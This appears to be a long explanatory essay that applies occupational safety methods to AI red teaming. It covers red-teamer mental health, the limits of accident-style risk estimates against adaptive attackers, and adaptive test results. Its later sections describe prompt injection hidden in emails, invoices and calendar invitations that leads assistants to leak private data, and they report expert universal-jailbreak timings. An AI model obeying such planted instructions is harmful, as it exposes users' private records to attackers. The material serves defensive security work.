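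This defense is reasonable, but if every failure is blamed on a bad audit, no accident could ever show that auditing itself doesn't work. In *Internal auditing of process safety*, a survey by the consultancy Risktec, only about 30% of respondents agreed that a major accident soon after an audit would be a failure of the audit. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, an Australian paper on safety audits, observes that the failure of financial audits to warn of famous corporate collapses seemed to increase enthusiasm for auditing.

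The company can avoid this by deciding in advance what its audit and its red team should be able to catch. For example, an engineer could plant five weaknesses in a test copy of the email assistant, such as a filter that skips one type of file or an approved list that includes a stranger's address. If the red team usually finds at least half of such weaknesses, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. The company could test the auditor in the same way, by removing the retest records from a few closed findings.

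The engineer should use invented client records and keep the test copy away from the real mail server. The red team should know that this will happen sometime during the year but not when, since people search harder if they know there is something to find.

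## Protecting the health of red teamers

The people who attack the email assistant are workers, so their employer has to manage the dangers of their jobs just as it would manage the dangers of a stamping press. Suppose the company wants to know whether the assistant would help someone threaten a former partner. A tester has to pose as that person, think up requests, read the threats the assistant writes, and try to get worse ones. A campaign may need hundreds of these conversations.

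### What the work exposes people to

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test digital content. Only nine were red teamers, but eight of them had worked with hate speech, and eight with material about self-harm. In an interview for the project, one red teamer described having to generate and sift through violence, racism and sexual content, including content that endangered children.

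Content moderators mostly judge material that someone else has made, whereas red teamers have to produce it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this can lead to moral injury, the guilt or shame people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Even a conversation with a machine may cause such guilt. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

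Some red teamers also see their warnings ignored. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the team should let the defenders win. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes performative if nobody tracks and fixes the problems it finds. Neither work measures the effect on testers' health. But moral injury can come from failing to prevent harm, so a growing backlog of severe findings may be a health problem as well as a technical one.

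Testers often have little power to object. One red team in the Chinese study consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing seventeen senior engineers. The essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, by Microsoft researchers Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), points out that outsourcing makes it harder for workers to claim legal protections. Confidentiality agreements can also stop them from speaking publicly about their conditions.

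### What researchers have measured in red teamers

Evidence on red teamers themselves is limited. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research in 2024. Pendse and colleagues reasoned from the experiences of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators rather than studying a sample of red teamers.

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 22 content workers in the summer of 2023, seven of whom did red teaming. Interviewees described moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Red teamers could feel worse about their work the better they were at making a model misbehave. The interviews show that these harms occur, but not how often. In the survey, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. When the researchers later presented their findings to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the three problems they were least inclined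 to recognize, although only one participant was an AI tester.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, where these universities carry a strong stigma. The researchers asked them to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult people like themselves, and took measurements before and after the session. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

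Distress rose sharply, by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about six people in seven would have felt worse afterward. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group, though their own self-esteem held steady. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and many took pride in protecting others from biased AI.

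The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of red teaming from that of reading insults or thinking about the stigma for 45 minutes. It also can't show what happens after months of such work. The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might react more strongly.

### Evidence from content moderators

Content moderators are the group most similar to red teamers for which clinical measurements exist. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. It also compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labeled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see disturbing material. The table shows the results for the American groups.

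| Measure | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire's cutoff for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, according to a clinical interview | 5% | 0% |
| Above the questionnaire's cutoff for depression | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, according to a clinical interview | 16% | 0% |
| Hazardous drinking, according to a questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

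The estimated rate of PTSD among moderators depends heavily on how it is measured. Five of the 19 American moderators met the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, and the rate in the international survey was almost the same. But trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19. That result is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 25%.

Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this figure comes from three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. If the three cases had fallen at random among the 45 people, all three would have been moderators about 7% of the time. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been ill already.

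Hours of exposure did not reliably predict symptoms, but most moderators in the study spent only about two to four hours a day on distressing material, so this doesn't show that long hours are safe. A poor workplace culture was associated with more depression in both the American and international samples, though depressed people may also judge their workplaces more harshly.

These rates may be too high for red teamers, who typically spent 15 hours a week with harmful content in Zhang and colleagues' survey, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours. Or they may be too low, because red teamers, unlike moderators, also have to play the abuser.

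### The guidance in ISO 45003

ISO published ISO 45003 in 2021 to help organizations protect psychological health within a safety system based on ISO 45001. It is guidance, so organizations do not have to follow its recommendations to get a certificate. It covers psychosocial hazards, which are features of a job's design, management or social setting that can harm people's mental or physical health. Examples include traumatic events, highly repetitive tasks, little control over one's work, poor support from managers and insecure employment, all of which a contract red teamer could face in one campaign.

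The company should manage these hazards through the same plan-do-check-act cycle as physical ones. The guidance distinguishes three levels of action: changing the work itself, helping workers and managers recognize and deal with the risks, and supporting people who have already been harmed, including when they return to work. Referring testers to a counselor covers only the third level.

The red team's hazard register should include hazards to its own members. One entry might be "testers pose as abusers and read threats for long periods," and the manager who controls schedules and staffing should own it. As with any other hazard, the company should look first for controls that don't rely on the worker's resilience.

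### Reducing exposure

Some tests become unnecessary if the company changes the product. If the email assistant can't generate images, nobody has to check whether it will produce violent or sexual ones.

For the tests that remain, another AI model can write many of the prompts and a classifier can grade the replies. The company can also reuse attacks from earlier campaigns. Reuse is already common enough that *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews, included both people who create red teaming datasets and people who reuse them. Reuse may also ease guilt. One tester told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to run a prepared prompt and think, "I didn't come up with this." But old prompts test only for known problems, so somebody still has to write new prompts.

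Testers can blur images, view them in black and white, or mute videos. These tools should be adjustable, because one worker in the same study needed to see images unfiltered to understand their context. The company should also limit who sees the results. A developer fixing a filter may need only a written description of an image.

Automation can increase the amount of disturbing material testers read. Suppose a tester reads 200 replies a day, of which 10 are severely disturbing. A classifier then removes 160 harmless replies, leaving 40, including the 10 severe ones. If the manager fills the rest of the day with replies filtered the same way, the tester will again read 200, but 50 of them will be severe. The company should therefore limit the number of severe replies each person reads, as well as the total. Pendse and colleagues raise the related concern that people may be left with the extreme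 material that automated tools handle badly.

People also have to label harmful content to train a classifier to recognize it. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees did this work and called it a chicken-and-egg problem. The company can at least keep the labels and reuse them so that other people don't have to repeat the work.

### What automation might miss

Many red teamers doubt that machines can replace their judgment. Ren and colleagues asked 15 practitioners about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but didn't rely on them, complaining of inaccurate results and a poor fit with their needs. Personal experience can help red teamers devise tests. One of Kim and colleagues' participants, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked a chatbot to play such a parent gossiping with a friend after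 an interview. An automated tool might never generate that scene, or might not flag a polite reply as demeaning.

This is a good reason to keep people involved, but not to make them do everything. AI models have improved greatly since most of these interviews, so a company should test current tools instead of assuming they still have the same faults. For example, it could have a classifier and two experienced testers independently grade the same 300 replies, chosen to include subtle cases. If the classifier reliably catches explicit threats but misses veiled ones, the testers can leave explicit threats to it. They should still check a small random sample of its grades, since a new version of the assistant may fail in new ways.

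The red teamers who best recognize a harm may also be the most hurt by it. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted a diverse team but warned that repeatedly reading offensive material about one's own group could have lasting effects. To limit this exposure, the company could ask members of that group to design a few scenarios and review uncertain cases, and use software to generate variations of the scenarios.

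### Limits, refusal and support

No study has established a safe number of hours for red teaming. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who worked with harmful content for longer without a break tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43), though the survey can't show that the longer hours caused the worse sleep. Kim and colleagues found a sharp rise in distress after only 45 minutes, so a single session may be harmful even when the weekly total is low. The company should set a cautious limit for each session, ask testers how they feel afterward and the next day, and adjust the limit based on their answers.

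Rotation reduces each person's exposure but spreads it among more people. It works best when testers alternate between disturbing topics and ordinary ones, such as whether the assistant confuses two people named Alex. Managers also need to check who gets which tasks. A woman in the Chinese study said her managers had gradually moved all the work on AI-generated pornography to women, after men complained that it affected their lives. This is mainly one person's account, but any company can check its own task records for a similar pattern.

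Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers adapt the routines actors use to leave a role behind. A tester could use a separate computer account for playing the abuser, log out at the end of the session and talk with colleagues about how it felt. These routines take little effort, although nobody has shown that they prevent harm to red teamers.

Testers also need to be able to refuse a topic or stop partway through. Gillespie and colleagues note that even permanent employees may not be able to turn down a request. ISO 45001 requires an organization to tell workers that they can leave a situation they believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger, and how it will protect them if they do. A disturbing assignment may not qualify, so the company needs a broader rule. Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time, for any reason, with full pay, and one person ended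 the task ten minutes early. At a company, the manager must also be able to postpone the test, or a colleague will have to work an extra shift when a tester refuses.

Counseling comes last because it mostly helps after the work has caused distress. Five of the nine red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had used professional support, compared with 72% of the whole sample. One interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors." Pendse and colleagues cite research in which moderators who talked with colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were not. People in the most distress may be the most likely to seek counseling, so the finding doesn't mean that it fails. The company should offer both counseling and opportunities to talk with colleagues, include contractors, and use counselors who don't report to it on individual workers.

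### Consulting contractors and volunteers

ISO 45001 defines a worker as anyone who does work under the organization's control, paid or unpaid. This can include contractors, agency staff and volunteers, to the extent that the organization controls their work. If the email assistant's maker hires a testing firm but chooses the topics and sets a daily quota, it can't treat the testers' distress as the firm's concern alone.

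The standard requires an organization to consult workers who aren't managers on matters such as its safety policy and its controls for contractors. It must also include these workers in identifying hazards, choosing controls and investigating incidents. It must give them the time, training and information to do so, and remove obstacles such as fear of reprisals.

For the campaign on threatening messages, the manager could show testers the planned topics, a description of the worst likely material and the proposed hours. The testers might point out that last year's data already covers half the scenarios, or that two hours of role-play is too long. They would then help set the limits, and the manager would explain why the company turned down any of their suggestions. *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle* (Bierbrier and Jetha, 2026) proposes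 bringing workers and safety professionals together with developers from the moment someone defines the problem an AI system should solve. The framework concerns workplaces that adopt AI, but the timing would also suit red teams, because the company can still drop a feature that would be harmful to test.

Contractors need paid time for these meetings. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that even a useful career event would be hard to attend because it would cut into required production hours. Contracts should also give freelancers the same session limits, right to stop and access to counseling as employees, and the same protection as people who report near misses. Confidentiality clauses should let testers discuss their health and working conditions as long as they don't reveal how an attack works. Pendse and colleagues suggest an organization like an actors' union, which could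 negotiate for red teamers at many companies.

Volunteers are harder to consult because they may take part for only an hour. The public red teaming event at DEF CON in 2023 drew more than 2,000 people and was open to children. An organizer could ask a few past volunteers to review the plan, let everyone choose their own topics and give clear warnings beforehand. Nobody used the therapists on call at the DEF CON event, but Gillespie and colleagues object to the claim that this shows the event was safe, since people may need help without asking for it. Organizers would learn more from a short, anonymous survey a few days later.

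## Why accident risk estimates fail against an attacker who adapts

A stamping press works the same way after the factory puts a guard on it, but a scammer whose emails stop fooling the assistant may switch to attachments, try a few thousand new wordings or buy a method from somebody else. The company can still copy a safety manager's register and retesting rules, but it can't safely copy their method of estimating likelihood.

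### What accident statistics assume

The usual method can work well for floods. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), flood analysts multiply the threat (how often a river carries a given amount of water), the vulnerability (the chance that the levee fails under that much water) and the consequence (the damage that follows). River records often go back only 50 to 100 years, so analysts also look for traces of older floods in the landscape. Even mature estimates of this kind can be uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, but analysts know roughly how uncertain their estimates are and can compare them with what later happens.

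Injury rates rely on similar assumptions. Hallowell and colleagues treat each hour of work as a trial that ends with or without an injury. They assume the chance of injury stays the same from hour to hour and that one hour's result doesn't affect the next. They acknowledge that some situations are more dangerous than others, but argue the differences average out over enough hours. A manager who uses last year's rate to plan for next year also assumes the factory will stay much the same.

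### The average and the maximum

Averaging makes sense for accidents because nobody chooses where they happen. Suppose an AI product has two weaknesses. Attempts on the first succeed 20% of the time, and attempts on the second succeed 18% of the time. If a share w of all attempts hits the first weakness, the success rate is:

average = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

With attempts split evenly, that is 19%. An attacker who has tried both will use only the better one, so the rate becomes:

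attacker's rate = max(p₁, p₂)

The developers now have enough time to take 18 percentage points off the two rates in total, in any combination.

| What the developers do | First weakness | Second weakness | Average | Attacker's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| Spend all their time on the first | 2% | 18% | 10% | 18% |
| Divide their time | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

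The plans in the last two rows have the same average, but against an attacker who picks the best route, the first barely lowers the success rate while the second halves it.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves a general version of this problem for a defender with a limited budget and several sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it has the most impact, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a proportional share.

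The maximum covers only the routes the company knows about. If a third route works 40% of the time and no tester has found it, the attacker's success rate is 40% in every row of the table.

### Attackers who keep trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. A worker who feeds a press thousands of times accumulates risk in the same way, but the worker is trying not to get hurt, and the factory will stop the press after an injury. An attacker can have a program make 5,000 attempts overnight and can keep using whatever works.

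Attackers also learn from failure, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and learns enough from every hundred failures to double that chance. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 96%. Without learning, it would be 39%.

An attack's success may also depend on its wording. A measured success rate of 0.1% might mean that every wording has a one-in-a-thousand chance, or that one wording in a thousand works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed wording, but may eventually find one that works by varying it, and can then succeed every time. The red team can tell these cases apart by repeating its successful attacks many times.

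### One method, many copies

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same email assistant, and each has an independent 1% chance of an accidental leak in a year. Together they would average ten leaks a year, with more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so an insurer could plan for them.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody discovers a method that works on every copy and uses it on all of them before anyone can respond. The average is still ten leaks a year, but there will be none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. The companies would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a leak, and could then conclude that the assistant is very safe.

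Factories share weaknesses too. A manufacturer may sell hundreds of presses with the same faulty bolt, but each bolt breaks separately, and the first few accidents usually give the manufacturer time to warn the other buyers. With software, an attacker can exploit the same flaw everywhere on the day it becomes known. The attacks on VulnCheck's decoy medical records systems began that quickly.

One advantage of sharing a model is that a supplier that hosts it can repair every copy at once. Companies that run downloaded copies have to install the repair themselves, and some will do so late.

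### Records of past attacks

A company may draw the wrong lesson even from data on real attacks. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with an invented record of 2,111 attacks of two types.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
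| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A defender who sees only the first row will strengthen the defenses against type A. But type B succeeds about twice as often for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the new defenses push attackers toward type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

A red team could produce the same illusion by always assigning its best testers to the email route and its interns to the attachments. It should record who made each attempt and have testers swap routes occasionally.

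Forecasts based on the past can also score well while being useless. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military program for forecasting political crises. The program's target was 80% accuracy and 70% precision. A crude model came close, mostly by predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. Because of this design, it missed every outbreak of conflict and every end to one. Similarly, a forecast that next month's attacks on the assistant will resemble this month's could be right for a year and then fail when somebody finds a new method.

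### Cox's critique of the terrorism formula

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security used much the same formula for terrorism as for floods: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox, who also criticized risk matrices, objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors.

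Suppose the email assistant's filter is off on one day in ten, and hidden instructions work 60% of the time on those days and never on the others. The average vulnerability is 6%. If attacks arrive on 10% of days, multiplying the two averages gives a 0.6% chance of a leak per day, which is correct as long as the attacks come at random. An attacker who can tell when the filter is off, and attacks on all of those days and no others, has a 6% chance of causing a leak per day, ten times the estimate.

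The multiplication does give the right result if vulnerability means the chance of success *given an attack*, which here is 60%. But the company could arrive at that figure only by knowing when the attacker strikes. Brown and Cox point out that an attacker who waits for a good opportunity will succeed more often per attack than one who doesn't, even against identical defenses. Vulnerability therefore has no single value until someone specifies how the attacker decides when to attack.

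Cox also objected that risks calculated this way can't be added together. If a scammer will use either an email or an attachment, but not both, adding the two risks counts one attack twice. And the scores don't show how best to spend a budget, because they don't measure how much a given fix would lower the risk.

### When the estimate or the attacker's research changes the attack

An attacker may read a risk assessment and change plans in response, whereas a flood forecast has no effect on the river. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker therefore chooses the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have no chance of occurring. A less confident attacker might choose whichever attack the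 experts rated most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

Keeping the assessment secret helps only partly. Attackers can infer much about the company's priorities from which attacks it blocks, and they can also do their own research.

In the example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts deaths from either to 200,000. With no further information, the attacker chooses B. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work switches to A if it won't. The table gives the resulting expected deaths.

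| Defender's choice | Attacker can't research B | Attacker can research B |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare heavily for B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Prepare lightly for both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The two original probabilities are the same in both columns, but the best defense depends on what the attacker can learn. The second column is probably the usual case for an AI product, because a scammer can often subscribe to the same assistant, attack a private copy until something works, and only then email the company.

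Brown and Cox add that better-informed attackers may sometimes pose less of a threat, because they may learn that an attack isn't worth trying. If the attacker in their example could research both A and B, there would be no attack 28% of the time. They call this the lowest-risk case for the defender, but by their own figures, every attack that did take place would succeed. The chance of a successful attack would therefore be 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who could research neither. Publishing evidence of strong defenses may deter some attackers, but letting them test the defenses freely can make a successful attack more likely.

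### The case for keeping the estimates

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues had defended expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that any probability, whether of an attack or a mechanical failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that Brown and Cox's toy examples don't show that the methods they prefer would work on real problems.

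Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Their logic is right, but their examples don't show how often the formula misleads people in practice, or that a more sophisticated model whose inputs are guesses would do better.

The National Research Council took a position between the two. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as headings for organizing information about terrorism, but concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool". The factors depend on one another. An analyst can in principle allow for this with conditional probabilities, but it is harder to represent the feedback when a decision that changes one factor also changes the others.

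Accident-style rates may also be good enough for setting a total budget. In *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, Schneier quotes an argument that terrorism outside war zones does too little damage to justify much more spending. It compares the risk from terrorism to that from home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States. A count of past deaths includes whatever terrorists chose to do, so it can inform such an argument. It can't show which building to protect, and one very large attack could change the average. Similarly, the company can use its count of real leaks to ask whether it spends too much on security overall, but not to decide whether to work on emails or attachments.

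### Treating the attacker as someone who decides

The main alternative is to work out what the attacker would do in response to each defense. Cox recommends models with two levels, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to every option and then picks the option with the least bad result. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a version with a third step. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. Health workers can hand out a vaccine after an attack only if somebody bought it beforehand. In symbols, the defender chooses the defense d that minimizes:

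maxₐ [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a)]

where a is the attack. This is a cautious rule. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender will do at least as well as the model predicts. The cost of that caution is that the defender may spend heavily on an attack nobody is able or willing to carry out.

The same chapter recommends red teaming as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents. But it warns that red teaming only reveals vulnerabilities and doesn't directly show how to divide money among defenses. An AI red team can show the company which attacks are possible, but someone still has to work out how attackers would respond to each fix.

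Game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options, which is seldom true of a company and an anonymous scammer. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua explore in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, drops this assumption. The defender models the attacker's decision but treats the attacker's aims and knowledge as uncertain.

In a simple example, hidden instructions succeed against the email assistant in 6% of test emails and 15.5% of test attachments. The company guesses that 70% of attackers try both routes and use the better one, while 30% use a cheap tool that sends only emails, so it expects about 13% of attempts to succeed overall. The developers then cut the attachment rate to 1%. If the company still assumes that 70% of attacks use attachments, it will expect the overall rate to fall to 2.5%. But the attackers who try both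 routes will switch to emails, so the overall rate will be 6%.

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) tried several methods on one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge the probability of each attack directly, especially when attackers adapt to the defenses. Models of the attacker's decision broke that judgment into smaller ones and showed how the risk shifted after each defensive move. The smaller judgments are still guesses, like the 70% above, so the company should try other values and see whether its decision changes.

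A manager who doesn't have time to do any of this can give less weight to guesses about attackers. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of the threat score from 0.20 to 0.10 for some of its grants, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about what terrorists would do.

### Accidents with motives and attackers with budgets

Accidents and attacks differ less than the formulas imply, because workers also respond to controls. The night shift props the press guard open because the guard slows the work, and staff at Texas City checked off safety requirements they hadn't met. A few employees commit deliberate sabotage. Even flood risk changes in response to protection, since people build on the land behind a better levee and the next flood that gets through does more damage.

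These cases weaken the assumption of a constant chance of harm in workplaces too, but most are easier to deal with than an attack. The night shift wants to meet its quota, not to get hurt. A manager can remove that motive by lowering the quota or buying a guard that is faster to use, but the company can't do much about a scammer's wish for money.

The company can still make the scam less profitable. If stolen records are worth $2,000 and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attempt is worth $2 on average. A scammer who pays a cent per attempt will continue, and one who pays $5 should stop. Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If the company blocks a sender after 100 suspicious emails, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%, compared with 99.3% for 5,000 emails. A scammer can still send 5,000 by using 50 addresses, but has to obtain the addresses first.

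Many attackers are lazy and use whatever method is already public. Against them, blocking known attacks does much more good than a worst-case calculation implies. But one skilled person may package a new method for the lazy ones to use, so a company shouldn't assume that today's attacks will stay unsophisticated.

Many AI failures don't involve an attacker. When the assistant confuses two people named Alex, nobody has studied its defenses or chosen when to trigger the mistake. The company can therefore estimate how often this will happen, just as a safety manager would, and update the estimate when the model changes.

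### Analyzing accidents and attacks together

Since one product can fail through both accidents and attacks, it may be wasteful to analyze the two separately. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose starting with the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state, rather than with the threat that exploits it. Their approach, STPA-Sec, is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way of finding hazards that treats accidents as failures of control.

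The analyst first lists the losses the organization can't accept, such as client records reaching a stranger. The next step is to draw who or what controls each part of the system: the employee instructs the assistant, the assistant asks to send a message, and the permission check allows or blocks it. The analyst then asks how each action could be unsafe. Only at the end, when looking for causes, does the method add deliberate ones. For the action "send a message", the result might look like this:

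| Unsafe action | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sending when it shouldn't | The assistant confuses two contacts | An invoice contains hidden instructions |
| Not sending when it should | A filter wrongly holds back a fraud warning | A scammer's email tells the assistant to ignore the bank |
| Sending too early or too late | A draft goes out before the employee has finished it | Hidden instructions delay a cancellation until a payment has gone through |
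| Sending for too long or stopping too soon | A fault makes the assistant repeat a message | An attacker sets up forwarding that nobody turns off |

Accidents and attacks often share a mechanism. The level gauge at Texas City gave a false reading by accident. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, also relied on false readings, which somebody had planted. An independent second measurement would be a sensible control against either.

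Starting from losses also lets the company act without first predicting every attacker. But the analysis lists causes without their likelihoods, so the company still has to think about how attackers choose. STPA-Sec also has a gap that matters for an email assistant. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* notes that STPA-Sec pays less attention to the confidentiality of data and gives analysts too little guidance. As its title suggests, the paper proposes following the data, which here would mean tracing client records through every step at which the assistant could read, copy or send them.

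The company can keep accidents and attacks in the same row of its register but should record their likelihoods differently. Confusion between similar names occurred in 3 of 500 staged requests, so the company can record an expected six or so errors a year if employees make 1,000 such requests in that time. For attacks that use hidden instructions, it should record the success rate of the most successful known method, how many attempts an attacker could make, and whether the method would also work on other customers' copies.

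The company shouldn't then combine these into one score. The National Research Council concluded that no single indicator could meaningfully combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters, but it was more hopeful about comparing measures that might reduce both. The company could compare its possible fixes the same way, by asking what each would do about the wrong Alex and what a scammer would try next.

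## What adaptive testing shows about AI defenses

After each fix, the company can have a tester play the scammer to learn what a real one would try next. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defense and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Fixed tests, such as the company's regression tests, only replay saved attacks, so a product can look safe in them and still look weak in an adaptive test.

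### Gemini against old and new attacks

Google DeepMind researchers ran both kinds of test on Google's Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a situation much like the email assistant's. A user asks the model to summarize an email or calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if the model then sends the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the user's earlier conversation, so the same instructions have to work in many different conversations.

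Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks to teach it to ignore the instructions in them. The researchers then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and ran automated attackers that could adapt to the new model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,799 prompts | 92% | 18% |
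| Best adaptive attack by email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Best adaptive attack by calendar invitation | 100% | 94.6% |

Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. Adaptation doesn't account for the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%. The fixed set covered other tools and more types of private data. Its 18% is also an average over many attacks, while the adaptive figures are for the single best attack, which is the one a real attacker would use.

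The training lowered the attack success rate by an average of 47 percentage points across three automated attack methods and both routes, email and calendar. Much of that drop came from one method that almost stopped working, and an attacker can abandon that method. For an attacker who picks the best of the three, the success rate fell by 46 points through email but only 5 through calendar. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference.

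The training also didn't make the best attacks harder to develop. The best email attack took 2,700 queries against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against Gemini 2.5. A highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

Before training Gemini 2.5, the researchers tried eight other defenses on Gemini 2.0, each against three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed with the defense in place did at least as well as attacks developed without it. In the other eight, they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses gave the automated attacker poor feedback without removing the weakness. A red team should therefore run both fixed and adaptive tests and report the higher success rate.

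Two imperfect defenses worked much better together. One of the eight defenses was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With the warning alone, Gemini 2.0 failed 10.8% of the time against the strongest calendar attack method. Gemini 2.5 failed 6.2% of the time with the warning and 94.6% without it. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private information. An email assistant that followed the warning strictly couldn't send a salary file even to the intended recipient.

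Gemini 2.5 is now an old model, but the problem extends beyond Google. An October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to defeat a system's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the system answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the newer one's, about 40 times as long.

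This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it comes from only two systems. The two times also measure different work, because the expert defeated the older system by finding and applying a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new method for the newer one. If somebody published that method, the next attacker might need only minutes.

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and progress on defenses has been uneven. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available methods, and even a well-defended model was usually much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's results, the speaker said one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and attributed the progress to companies' investment in specific defenses.

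More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

### Results from the 2026 system cards

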